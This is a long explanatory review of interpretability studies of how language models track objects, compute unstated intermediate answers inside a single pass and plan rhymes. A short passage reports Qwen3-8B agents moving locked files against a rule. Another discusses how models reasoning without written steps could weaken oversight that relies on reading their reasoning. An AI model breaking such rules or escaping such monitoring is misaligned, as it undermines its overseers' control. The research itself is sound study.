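Tang and colleagues looked for a representation in pretrained language models that is updated as a text describes changes. Each of their texts describes seven boxes and then gives up to twelve instructions to put a new object into a box, remove an object or move one to another box. The text ends with a phrase such as "Box 1 contains the", which the model must complete. Most of the experiments used CodeLlama-13B, with further tests on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 70B.

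The task is hard for these models. With two worked examples in the prompt, Llama 3.1 70B gave the exact contents of a box 91% of the time after one change to that box and 57% after seven. CodeLlama-13B never got above 38% with any prompt the researchers used. The first word of its answer was right more often, in 91% of texts with a single put instruction and 84% of those with a single remove instruction. The experiments on how it carries out these instructions mostly concern that first word.

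The researchers trained linear probes on the activation at the final "the". Global probes had to identify which box held a given object. Local probes only had to determine whether the object was in the box the text was asking about. In CodeLlama-13B, the global probes scored below 0.3 on objects mentioned in the text, compared with about 0.12 for guessing. The local probes scored nearly 0.9, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Other probes could easily tell which objects the text had mentioned, so the activation seems to contain the list of objects but not which box each one is in. Llama 3.1 70B showed the same pattern.

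The local probes' accuracy of 0.9 overstates how well they work, because most of the mentioned objects are in other boxes, so answering "not here" is usually right. The probes found 63% of the objects that were in the box, and 57% of the objects they assigned to it were actually there. Probes at the box numbers in the earlier instructions had almost the same accuracy, 88%, but found only 29% of the objects, and only 13% of the objects they assigned to a box were actually there. The contents of a box are therefore much easier to read once the question has named it.

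The model could still apply the instructions one after another as the final token passes through the layers. If so, the box's earlier contents should be readable in earlier layers and its final contents in later ones. Tang and colleagues found no such order in either CodeLlama-13B or Llama 3.1 70B, using only texts for which the models answered correctly. They conclude that the models collect the relevant information in parallel when the question becomes clear.

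### How models put, remove and move objects

Models process a put instruction much like the initial description. Path patching showed that both rely on the kind of binding circuit described in the last section. The attention heads that bind the object to its box are mostly different in the two cases, but one set can largely replace the other. Both circuits carry position information in the same parts of the residual stream. CodeLlama-13B often had trouble combining the results. It tended to name either the original objects or those added later, and gave the box's complete contents in only 19% of cases.

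Removal is harder to study because success means a word does not appear. Tang and colleagues therefore compared each object's logit with and without a remove instruction in the text. The instruction raised the logits of most objects but raised the removed object's logit the least, so that object fell in the ranking. It also fell, though by less, when the instruction was about a different box than the question.

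Probes could detect the removal of an object from a particular box, both at the object's token and at the box number in the instruction. Erasing the information the probes had used at the object's token in early layers made the model name the removed object again, but erasing it at the box number had no effect on removal. The model therefore seems to rely on a "remove tag" attached to the object, regardless of the box. In the original dataset this always gives the right answer, because no object is in two boxes at once.

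A move instruction combines both mechanisms. The object gets a remove tag, and the model binds it to the new box.

The remove tag is only part of the explanation. Suppression is stronger when the instruction concerns the right box, which suggests that the models also have a weaker, box-specific mechanism. The researchers couldn't trace the circuit that connects the tag to the answer. Patching position information from the remove instruction redirected the answer in only about 15% of cases.

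### How removing a hat from the wrong box hides it in the right one

If removal ignores which box is named, the model should make mistakes on some simple texts. Suppose the hat is in Box 3 and the text continues with "Remove the hat from Box 0". Box 0 has no hat, so the hat is still in Box 3. But the instruction puts a remove tag on "hat". When the model has to complete "Box 3 contains the", the binding circuit makes "hat" more likely, while the tag makes it less likely. If the tag's effect is strong enough, the model leaves out the hat.

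Tang and colleagues tested 300 texts of this kind and 300 of each of two other kinds. They then tried to repair the failures by erasing the tag at the object's token in a single layer. The repair rates are for the layer where this worked best.

| Text | Failures, CodeLlama-13B | Failures, Llama 3.1 70B | Failures repaired, 13B | Failures repaired, 70B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Removes an object from a box that doesn't contain it | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
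| Removes one of two identical objects from its box | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| Removes an object and then puts it into a box again | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

The smaller model often made the predicted mistakes, and erasing the tag fixed most of them in the first two rows. Even with the tag erased, CodeLlama-13B would still be wrong on about 29% of all texts in the hat test. Erasing the tag worked less well in texts where the object was put back, probably because the model also has to determine which instruction came last.

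Llama 3.1 70B almost always got that case right. Its 50% repair rate means little because it is based on about three texts (1% of 300). More important, a tag that suppressed a word for the rest of the text would have made the model fail here, so the larger model must have some way for a later put instruction to override an earlier removal. It still failed the hat test about half the time.

### Following a swap

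Patching provides further evidence that models wait for the question. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) tested four Gemma and Llama models on texts such as one that says Box R contains a rabbit and Box S contains a sock, then swaps the contents of the two boxes and asks about Box R.

After the swap, the models appear to leave the sock bound to Box S instead of immediately binding it to Box R. When asked about Box R, they appear to look up Box S. The patching results suggest this because information about the sock went directly from its original mention to the end of the prompt, while information about the boxes passed through the swap instruction and the question.

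The researchers also replaced the activation at the period after the swap instruction. If that activation contained the updated state of every box, replacing it should have changed the answers about all the boxes, but it affected only the box the question was about. Replacing the activation at the end of the prompt had a larger and more consistent effect, but this is partly guaranteed for any patch at the last position. The limited effect at the period is therefore more informative, and it also shows that some information about the swap is available before the question.

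In Gemma 2 9B, a circuit of 38 of the model's 672 attention heads gave the right object 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of heads. The main experiments used only three boxes and one swap. Oh and Demberg got the same information-flow results when they added boxes and an irrelevant second swap, but they didn't test longer chains of changes.

### Tracking objects in stories

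Drożdż and Heilbron tested tracking in more natural texts, using short stories about someone tidying a room. In one, Mia puts a pen into a box, moves a coin from a drawer to a basket, finds a wallet there and puts it into the box. The model must then say where one of the objects ended up.

The study compared models with 48 people, who had 40 seconds to read each story. The participants answered 75% of the questions correctly when they typed the location and 79% when they chose between two options. Accuracy on typed answers fell from 87% on the simplest stories to 65% on the most complex ones they saw. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B were nearly perfect at every level of complexity.

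For smaller models, an answer counted as correct if the model gave the right continuation a higher probability than a wrong one. Accuracy in the Pythia family rose from 53.5% at 70 million parameters to 89.6% at 12 billion, and the 410-million-parameter model already matched the participants. Replacing ordinary objects with invented words or unlikely things, such as a volcano, changed accuracy by no more than three percentage points, so the models weren't just guessing from where objects usually belong.

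The story task requires a model to locate one object, while the box task requires it to list everything in a box. This difference may explain why these results seem to conflict with CodeLlama-13B's poor performance on the boxes. In Drożdż and Heilbron's example stories, the last place mentioned for an object is also where it ends up. A model could answer by finding the latest statement about the coin, without keeping track of the room. Drożdż and Heilbron looked only at outputs, and they acknowledge that their study can't identify the method the models used.

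### A decoder that does the tracking itself

Finding the latest mention of an object isn't always enough to locate it. If Mary picks up a football and walks to the garden, the football is in the garden too, even if no sentence says so. *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (Liu, 2026) tried to reconstruct the location of every object after each sentence of such stories, using activations from the middle of Qwen2.5-7B.

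The most informative version of the decoder estimates where each person is and who is holding each object. It can carry these estimates forward from one sentence to the next and change them when the current sentence describes an event. A fixed rule then gives the object's location $O_t$ after sentence $t$:

$$O_t = \begin{cases} \text{the holder's location after sentence } t & \text{if someone holds the object} \\ O_{t-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

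This method got 98.1% of the locations right, but a control experiment showed that the decoder could do all the tracking itself as long as it received information about each new event. When Liu replaced Qwen's activations with the input embeddings of the current sentence, which contain no information about earlier sentences, accuracy was 98.5%. The method's accuracy therefore doesn't show that Qwen itself keeps track of the locations.

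Simpler decoders that treated each sentence separately did much worse. A linear probe for object locations was right 42.0% of the time and never reconstructed a complete story. A decoder that estimated people's locations and who held each object, without carrying anything forward from earlier sentences, reached 46.2%. As in Tang and colleagues' results, the full state was hard to read from one activation, but these results come from a single layer and only the last token of each sentence.

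### When the model has to update an old answer

Looking up the latest statement also fails when a text reports a change without giving the result. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) tested this with models acting as agents that move unlocked files. The prompt gives the initial state of each file's lock and later reports that a lock has been toggled (switched from locked to unlocked or the reverse). To determine the lock's current state, the model has to combine its initial state with every later change.

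When Qwen3-8B had to act without writing out any reasoning, 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule against touching locked files. When it reasoned before each command, the rate was at most 2.3%. The prompt contained the full history in both cases, so the difference came from whether the model worked out the current state. Without reasoning, answers to direct questions about the locks were also less reliable after a lock was toggled, and Qwen3-8B tended to favor the outdated state.

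Keeping old notes in the prompt did not solve the problem. In one test, a note correctly described a file as unlocked, and a later event locked it. Qwen3-8B still moved the file in 31 of 75 cases without fresh reasoning, and in 21 with it.

*Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern across several tasks. Nearly all models were almost perfect when nothing changed, but smaller and older ones, such as Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5, got much worse after two updates. Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o remained more accurate, especially when they wrote out their reasoning.

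### How far the results conflict

The Othello and box experiments gave opposite results on whether a model keeps a representation of the current state that it updates after each change, but their models were trained differently. The Othello model had to predict a legal move after every move, so it needed information about the board at every step. The shuffle models likewise had to give the current arrangement after every change. Language models learn from ordinary text, where predicting the next word rarely depends on the contents of every box.

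Tang and colleagues suggest another reason. In the box texts, the answer is a word the model can find in the prompt, whereas in the shuffle task the model has to compute the arrangement. This would explain why their models collect information at the end while the shuffle models combine changes across layers. No experiment has yet separated the effect of training from the effect of naming the objects.

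The results about layers may also conflict less than they seem to. A shuffle model using the doubling method stores combined changes, such as "move the first object to the end", rather than the arrangement after each step. The probes on the box texts tested for a box's earlier contents, so they could show that the models don't produce those contents one after another, but they weren't designed to detect combined changes.

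### What linear probes at chosen tokens can miss

The global probes scored low, so a linear probe could not easily read the complete arrangement from the final token, but the model may still represent it. In the Othello model, the board also seemed to lack a simple linear form until researchers used the right labels. A language model might likewise organize objects by their order of mention or their latest instruction, which box numbers would capture poorly, or it might use a nonlinear code. The researchers also trained the global probes on only about 5,000 sentences, with 100 possible objects, so each probe had few examples of its object in any particular box.

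The information could also be spread across the text, with each box's current contents stored at the token where that box last appeared. No single activation would then contain every box's contents. Tang and colleagues checked for this by probing the box numbers in each instruction, but only in the last layer, whose output the model can't use when it processes later tokens. If the model stored a box's contents for later use, the middle layers would be a better place to look.

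Patching doesn't require guessing the right labels, so the swap experiments strengthen the case that models work out an entity's state only after the question appears. But Oh and Demberg replaced activations at one position at a time when they traced the flow of information, so they could also have missed a representation spread over several tokens.

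## Intermediate answers computed within a single pass

In the box experiments, the model had to find a word that was already in the prompt, but some questions depend on a word that isn't there. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model could work out that the animal is a spider and then recall that spiders have eight legs. It could also have learned in training that "legs" and "webs" often occur near "8", and so get the right answer without identifying any animal. Both methods produce the same token, so researchers have to examine the model's intermediate layers to tell which one it uses.

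### Swapping the spider for an ant

The J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as it processes this prompt. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* swapped the J-lens coordinates of "spider" and "ant" at every token position and left the rest of each activation unchanged. The model's top answer changed from "8" to "6". An association between webs and eight can't explain the new answer, because nothing in the prompt suggests six legs. Later layers seem to retrieve the number of legs for whichever animal is represented in the residual stream.

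Researchers call a question two-hop when answering it takes two facts in a row. The best-known example asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which a model can answer by first identifying the state as Texas. It comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Earlier, Li and others, a different team from the Othello researchers, had used the logit lens to read the unstated entity in two-hop questions, and had changed the answers by patching along the directions the lens gave.

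An unspoken step can also be a decision. In one of the Anthropic experiments, the prompt listed past choices between A and B, ending in A, and said the latest outcome had made the model either happy or sad. The model had to consider whether to repeat or switch, then answer with one character. At the prompt's final period, the J-lens showed "repeat" and "continuation" in the happy version, and "switch" and "change" in the sad one. Both versions named both strategies, so repetition of the prompt's words doesn't explain this difference. Swapping the directions for the two strategies reversed the choice in both versions. Nanda finds this case particularly convincing because a model that was only predicting the token after the period would not need to represent a strategy there.

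The unspoken word may be in another language. When the researchers asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the model answered with the Chinese character for "big", but the lens also showed the English words "big" and "bigger". Swapping these for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese character for "long". Nanda is more cautious about this result because corresponding English and Chinese words probably have similar vectors, and English tokens could rank higher in the lens just because their unembedding vectors are slightly longer.

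### A real step or a disguised answer

The Anthropic researchers tested such swaps on 50 two-hop prompts, replacing each intermediate with a random alternative from the same category. They counted a swap as successful only if the answer it implied became the model's top prediction. This happened in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models tested, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

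In Sonnet 4.5, swaps of the intermediates took effect about 17% earlier at the median than swaps of the answers, which suggests that the model uses the intermediate before it has computed the answer. If swapping the intermediates worked only by directly exchanging the answers, because the vector for "spider" contains a little of "8" and the vector for "ant" a little of "6", both kinds of swap should work at the same depth.

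Nanda describes a related possibility, using the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". The word "champagne" might activate a general direction for French things, and the rest of the prompt a direction for capital cities. Adding the two could give "Paris" without the model identifying France. In that case, "France" and "Paris" would both be by-products of the same French direction, and swapping either should work about equally well. Nanda thinks the difference in depth makes this unlikely for Claude.

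The evidence from Qwen 3.6 27B is weaker. When Nanda's team repeated the two-hop test on this model, swapping the intermediates had some effect, but swapping the answers always worked better. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy and included too many pairs like France and Paris, whose vectors may be closely related. The replication therefore doesn't show whether Qwen answers such questions in two steps.

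The Anthropic researchers also tested whether the J-lens directions matter more than other information about the same concept. For each unspoken intermediate, such as China, they averaged the activations from prompts that hinted at it in different ways and asked different things about it, then subtracted the average for all intermediates. This gave a direction for each concept that did not depend on the J-lens. The J-space component of each direction, built from 25 J-lens vectors, typically made up only 10 to 15% of the direction's variance.

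On 90 two-hop prompts, swapping only the J-space components produced the implied answer 61% of the time, about the same as swapping the J-lens vectors (60%). Swapping the much larger remainders worked 28% of the time, so the remainders also contain usable information about the country. But when the researchers held the relevant J-space coordinates at their original values, swapping the remainders worked only 6% of the time. Later layers therefore seem to use the remainder mostly by writing the country back into the J-space.

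### Arithmetic in the right order

When a problem has two unspoken steps, researchers can check whether the intermediate answers appear in the right order. The Anthropic team gave Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", and it correctly answered 49. If the model computes this as a person would, it should get 21, then 42, then 49.

All three numbers rose together in the J-lens rankings at first. Then 21 reached the top about 71% of the way through the layers, 42 at about 79%, and 49 only in the final layers. In a separate experiment, the researchers located the steps without the J-lens. They took the average activation over prompts where an intermediate had some other value, subtracted the average for its true value, and added the difference at a single layer. Changing 21 altered the answer only around 71% of the way through, changing 42 did so around 79%, and changing 49 did so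 only near the end.

The researchers also built an attribution graph from J-lens vectors for the same sum in Sonnet 4.5. Besides the numbers, it contained the word "doubled", which suggests that the model had combined "times" and "2" into one operation before applying it. Swaps confirmed that each of these concepts affected the rest of the calculation as expected:

| Concept replaced | Replacement | Calculation this implies | Answer that became most likely or much more likely |
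|---|---|---|---:|
| 21 | 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 | 133 |
| 42 | 63 | 63 + 7 | 70 |
| doubled | tripled | 21 × 3 + 7 | 70 |

The same number, 63, led to different answers depending on which intermediate result it replaced. If the swap had merely pushed the model toward outputting a particular number, it would not have mattered which result was replaced.

Swapping 4 or 17 in the first addition for another number had essentially no effect, so the model seems to add them outside the J-space, and only the result then appears in it. Swapping the 7 had a partial effect. Most of the influence on the answer in this graph came from parts of the activations that the J-lens could not identify, so the steps it did identify only partly explain how the model does the sum. Nanda's team did not reproduce the arithmetic results on Qwen.

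Claude can also do arithmetic unrelated to the text it is writing. In another experiment, the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a crooked painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven" in successively later layers. In the last few layers it showed "edly", the token needed to finish the word. Neither number helps predict that token, and neither appeared in the output.

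The instruction to concentrate may matter less than this suggests. In tests that asked Claude models to hold an item or a sum in mind, mentioning it in the prompt without that instruction worked almost as well. Telling the model not to think about the item left it in the J-space about as often as just mentioning it did. Calling the item irrelevant to the task kept it out more effectively.

### When the swaps fail

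Once a model has identified a country, it might use a single representation of that country to find its capital, language and continent, or a separate one for each. To test this, the Anthropic researchers replaced "France" with "China" in the J-space in the same way for every question. The answers changed to Beijing, Chinese and Asia, as one would expect if the different computations used the same representation.

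The full test was less successful. It covered sixteen kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words, with twelve swaps for each. Only 76 of the 192 swaps put the implied answer first, and doubling their strength raised this to 101. At normal strength, the swaps worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of the 48 with number words. The success rate for months fell in between, and swaps with animals rarely worked. When a swap failed, the model usually kept its original answer, but the implied answer had often moved up the ranking.

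The strength of the original concept in the J-space predicted well whether a swap would succeed. This fits the researchers' account, since swapping a concept that is barely present should have little effect. But it doesn't explain why number words are so weakly present. The model may process small numbers outside the J-space, or its directions for them may differ from those of the number tokens. The arithmetic test shows that J-lens vectors can work for numbers the model has computed, such as 21 and 42, even though swapping the 4 and 17 in the prompt did almost nothing.

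Some failures are clearly due to the lens, which has no single vector for a name that the model splits into several tokens. The researchers therefore built a variant. They had Claude write passages that lead up to a given word, averaged the activations just before the word would appear, and turned these averages into directions that distinguish one word from another. In one test, the model had to give the nationality of a composer identified only by two ballets, *Swan Lake* and *The Nutcracker*, and it answered "Russian". Swapping the variant's Tchaikovsky and Beethoven directions changed the answer to "German", but swapping the J-lens vectors for the first tokens of the two names did not.

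### What the model does without the J-space

As described earlier, replacing "Spanish" with "French" while Claude read a Spanish passage changed its answer about the language but not the language it wrote in. The researchers tried the same swap with other tasks on eight such passages. Asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model switched from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. Asked for the country's currency before the euro, it switched from the peseta to the franc. It could still detect a French sentence inserted into the Spanish text. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all these tasks, so seeing a word there doesn't show that the model is using it for the task.

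In other cases, the information enters the J-space only when a task calls for it. To continue a text with fixed-width lines, a model has to track how many characters it has written. While Claude did this, no numbers appeared in the lens, and replacing any count in the forties with one in the sixties did not affect where it broke the line. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared at twenty positions, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for the first letter of the count, numbers appeared at even more positions, and the swap changed the answer from "F" to "S". The results were similar across eleven passages.

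To see what the J-space contributes more broadly, the researchers removed its main contents by erasing each activation's components along its ten most active J-lens vectors, at every token position in a range of layers. They left out the vectors for the model's ten most likely next words, so that the test would affect its reasoning more than its ability to produce a particular word. With the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-hop questions dropped from nearly perfect to nearly zero.

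Predictions on ordinary text changed much less. Where they did change, the model often remained fluent but no longer used something it had inferred from the context, such as the nationality of the botanist after whom a species was named. Unstated intermediate answers therefore help with some ordinary next-word predictions as well as with puzzles.

In tests on fourteen tasks, Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as before on multiple-choice exams, judging sentiment and finding answers in a passage. On analogies, summaries, translation, poetry and decoding a simple cipher, it scored well below an intact Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes the surviving abilities as automatic and includes recalling simple facts among them. But the model also did much worse on TriviaQA, which tests factual recall without multiple-choice options.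 Whether a task requires producing an answer or only recognizing one may matter as much as whether the processing is automatic or deliberate. The researchers acknowledge that they can't predict which tasks will need the J-space.

### Where the J-space works and how much it holds

The J-space seems to play this role only in the middle of the network, which in Sonnet 4.5 runs from about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers. In earlier layers, the J-lens rankings look close to random. In the middle layers, a few words stand out clearly and tend to stay near the top from one token to the next. In the final layers, the token the model is about to produce replaces them. When the researchers compare how the J-lens vectors are arranged in different layers, the layers also form three blocks, with boundaries at similar depths.

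All these measurements rely on the J-lens, but an experiment that doesn't use it also supports the earlier boundary. When inputs are ambiguous, activations start to settle on one interpretation at about the same depth. Nanda's team found similar blocks in Qwen, but the boundaries were less clear and the middle seemed to contain two or three overlapping bands.

A model can also use the same concept differently at different depths. The Anthropic researchers gave Claude sentences that suggested a country without naming it, such as one about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They then asked it to name either that country or a different one. Erasing "France" in the later part of the band made the model less likely to say "France" in response to either question. Erasing it in the earlier part hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but made the model say "France" about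 five times as often when asked for a different country, apparently because it needs to represent a word before it can avoid saying it.

Estimates of how much the J-space holds depend on what counts as one item. About 25 J-lens vectors are typically active above chance at a given layer and token position, but many of them can belong to the same idea. After Claude had read just a few items in a list of 80 animals, nearly every animal word was among the lens's top 25 at some layer, including animals it had not read yet. The model was probably representing the category rather than remembering each word. When the listed words were unrelated, only about six of those it had read were present at any point, and only one or two in any single layer. When the list changed from animals to colors, the animal words disappeared within a few words.

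Doing a calculation seems to leave less room for other content at the same token. When the researchers told Claude to think about two unrelated topics while copying a sentence, both often appeared at the same token, about as often as chance would predict. A topic and the answer to a sum rarely appeared together. The answer was present at only 9% of the tokens where the other task's content appeared, or the reverse, compared with 29% in a control. The answer still appeared at some point in the copied sentence in 72% of trials, down from 95% when the sum was the model's only extra task.

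### A global workspace?

The Anthropic researchers compare the J-space to a structure that some neuroscientists believe explains conscious access in the brain. According to global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, many specialized brain systems work in parallel outside our awareness. We become aware of information when it enters a small shared workspace that makes it available to all these systems, and we can then talk about it and use it in reasoning. The comparison is about how information is used, and the researchers take no position on whether Claude has subjective experiences.

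The J-space resembles such a workspace in that it holds little at a time, the same contents can serve different tasks, and it has unusually strong connections to the rest of the network. In the middle layers, feed-forward parts amplify J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions, but amplify the output directions of ordinary neurons about as much as random ones. The researchers identified a small group of attention heads that copy J-space contents between token positions. Switching off these heads left 67% of the top 25 words in the lens unchanged at the most affected layers, compared with 86% for random heads. The model's top next-token prediction changed at only 5% of positions.

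Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, call the discovery a landmark in consciousness research. They helped develop the neural version of global workspace theory, so they have an interest in its success, but they also point out important differences between Claude and the brain. In the brain, information competes for access to the workspace and enters it suddenly, in a process called ignition. They do not consider this fully demonstrated in Claude, although the later experiments with ambiguous inputs and simultaneous tasks support it to some extent. An estimate of 25 active concepts also far exceeds the three or four items usually attributed to human working memory. They suspect that the lens counts several aspects of one idea separately, and the list experiments seem to confirm this.

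The brain keeps its workspace active through loops between regions, but a forward pass has no loops. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that successive layers and the repeated production of tokens could partly replace these loops. They add that Claude has no body and no lasting memory of individual conversations. One of their proposed tests, based on conditioning experiments, checks whether the J-space helps connect information across a gap. In the version for Claude, the first word of a sequence determines the last, with a varying number of distracting words in between. In preliminary results, removing the J-space made the model worse at predicting the last word after longer gaps, but not when the two words were adjacent.

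Butlin, Shiller and colleagues, who study possible consciousness in AI systems, raise a more basic objection in another invited commentary. They accept that Claude has a privileged set of representations that it can report and reason with, but argue that these may not form a single system. Representations for arithmetic and for creative writing, for example, could each have wide effects through separate mechanisms. The J-lens might group them together simply because it selects directions that affect later output, and this selection would also make their unusually wide effects inside the network less surprising. Butlin and colleagues consider the evidence about attention heads suggestive but inconclusive, because the scores are averages and the heads might copy only parts of the J-space. They also note that the theory describes a workspace connecting distinct specialized modules, which the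 Anthropic researchers have not shown that Claude has.

This dispute matters little for the claim that models compute intermediate answers without writing them out. Nanda is persuaded that Claude has a kind of working memory for these answers, but offers no strong opinion on whether it is a global workspace. The swaps and the ordered arithmetic steps would be evidence of such a memory even if the comparison with the brain were wrong.

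Nanda's team also found possible intermediates that the Claude experiments could not have revealed. These are the Chinese phrases mentioned earlier, such as "what does it mean", which appear in Qwen's lens on ambiguous sentences. Given "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", the model normally explained the pun, but when the team steered against these phrases, it praised eggs as a healthy breakfast. Steering had similar effects on rhymes and other wordplay. However, the team used few, hand-picked prompts, and merely erasing the phrases' directions had little effect, so it is unclear whether the model needs them to resolve the ambiguity.

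### Unspoken and written steps

A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps can build on one another. A model can get around this limit by writing out an intermediate result and using it in later passes. The ablation experiment shows that written steps can partly replace the J-space. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, removing the J-space hurt Claude's performance much less when it wrote out its reasoning than when it had to answer directly.

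Stronger models need to write down fewer intermediate steps. Nanda notes that leading models can do arithmetic with two or three dependent steps in a single pass, and expects larger and more capable models to do more. In the Anthropic tests where models were told to hold something in mind, the J-lens also tended to show the intended content more often in larger models. This is only indirect evidence of greater ability, since the lens might work better on larger models.

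This trend would make it harder to monitor models by reading their written reasoning. The hardest tasks still lead models to write out their steps, because these tasks require more steps than a single pass allows. Nanda expects this safeguard to weaken and sees tools for reading internal states as a backup. Those tools might also become less reliable if developers train models to reason in vectors instead of text, because the directions inside those models could correspond less closely to the words a lens can output.

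## Rhyming couplets as a test of planning

Most of the intermediate answers in the last section helped to produce the next token, but a plan has to last longer. Here, a model plans if it represents a word before producing it and uses that representation to choose the words leading up to it. Attention can keep such a representation available for a whole line of verse.

Rhyming couplets are suited to testing for planning because the first line limits how the second can end before the model starts writing it. In the example that several teams have studied, the prompt asks for a rhyming couplet and supplies the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The second line has to end in something like "rabbit" or "habit", but the model must first write several other words. Those words don't have to rhyme, so researchers can check whether the model uses them to lead up to the ending.

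### Writing toward a rhyme or finding one at the end

A model could either improvise or plan the second line of a couplet. If it improvised, it would start the line without having chosen an ending, look back at "grab it" near the end, and choose whichever rhyme fitted what it had already written. If it planned, it would choose "rabbit" first and then write a line that leads to that word. Both methods can produce the same couplet, so a good rhyme isn't evidence of planning.

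*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) divides planning into two parts. In forward planning, the model represents a later word or some property of it, such as its sound. In backward planning, the model uses that representation to choose the words in between. Forward planning alone is weak evidence that a model plans its rhymes, because a model that improvises must also remember how "grab it" sounds, and that memory already represents a property of the word it will need. Planning differs from improvising in the middle of the line, where a planner's words should change if researchers change the planned rhyme.

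### Claude's rabbit

Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, completed the carrot couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They built an attribution graph for the last word, expecting to find improvisation, with features for the rhyme and features for the meaning coming together just before "rabbit". Instead, an important part of the circuit was at the line break, the token between the two lines. There, features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before the model had written any of the second line.

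When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". They also suppressed both candidate words and added a feature for "green", which they had found in another poem, at each token position in turn. This changed the final word only when they did it at the line break.

The word "like" is the evidence for backward planning. In a second attribution graph, the "rabbit" features promoted features that are usually active before phrases such as "like a". Hunger is naturally compared to a starving rabbit, but it can be called a habit without a comparison, so suppressing "rabbit" removed the comparison along with the word "rabbit".

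To test how widely this works, Lindsey and colleagues injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases, and the line usually made sense. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model normally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit", "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". Neither word rhymes with "light", so the injection overrode the rhyme.

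These injections show that features at the line break can control a whole line, but not how often the model uses them that way on its own. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The network that supplied the features may have missed some, or the model may not always plan.

### From "coming fight" to "morning light"

Newer Claude models give similar results with other tools. When Anthropic applied natural language autoencoders to a couplet, the descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations mentioned ending on "rabbit" before the model wrote the word. The rhyme can therefore be decoded from the activations, and a J-lens experiment also tested whether a model uses it.

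*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* presents a rhyming couplet as an example of an unspoken intermediate. The first line was "The soldier marched into the night". At the start of the second line, the J-lens showed "fight", and the model went on to write "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers swapped the J-lens coordinates of "fight" and "light", the model's next word after "Prepared to face the" changed from "coming" to "morning", and the line ended in "morning light".

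The change to the earlier word is better evidence of planning than the change of rhyme. If the swapped direction had affected only the rhyme word, the line would have ended in "coming light". Instead, the word before the rhyme became "morning", which suits the new ending, as one would expect if the model used the planned rhyme to choose the words before it.

This is only one couplet, and strengthening "light" might make "morning" more likely simply because the two words often occur together. The researchers also made the swap at every token position, so the experiment can't show where the plan is, whereas Lindsey and colleagues could trace the plan in their experiment to the line break. Nanda's team did not reproduce the lens's poetry results on Qwen 3.6 27B.

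### Steering rhymes in 23 open models

Attribution graphs need expensive auxiliary networks, and outside researchers can't examine Claude's activations. Maar and colleagues therefore used simple steering on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They collected 105 first lines for each of ten rhyme families, such as words that rhyme with "light". To turn an "-ing" couplet into an "-ight" couplet, they changed the activation $h$ at a single token near the end of the first line:

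$$h' = h + 1.5\,(\bar h_{\text{-ight}} - \bar h_{\text{-ing}})$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation at that position over 85 first lines from the family. The researchers tested steering on the remaining 20 lines, using the layer and position where it worked best for each model.

With steering, most models ended the second line in the new rhyme about as often as they ended it in the correct rhyme without steering. After the line "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B normally continued with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered toward "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The two lines diverge four words before the rhyme.

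Maar and colleagues also tested whether the middle of a line leads to its rhyme. One model followed a line ending in "brick" with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". The researchers deleted the first line and the word "trick", then let the model finish what was left. Without the first line, the model should favor words that rhyme with "brick" only if the remaining words lead to them. In all 23 models, the original rhyme family came up more often than the other families did on average. Lines written while a model was steered toward a different rhyme favored that rhyme about as much.

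A model that improvises its rhymes could pass this test to some extent. If it ended each line as soon as a rhyming word would fit, its lines would favor their rhymes because of where they stopped. Changes early in a line are harder to explain this way. In one example with Gemma 3 27B, steering changed the most likely word directly after the opening "Now" from "it" to "all".

Steering at the last word of the first line affected every model. Steering at the line break, where Claude's plan was, had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Consistent with this, a sparse autoencoder feature in Gemma 2 9B responds to words that rhyme with "night" and to the line break after a first line ending in such a word. It does not respond to the line break after the second line, when no further rhyme is due. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B responds to the words but not to the line break.

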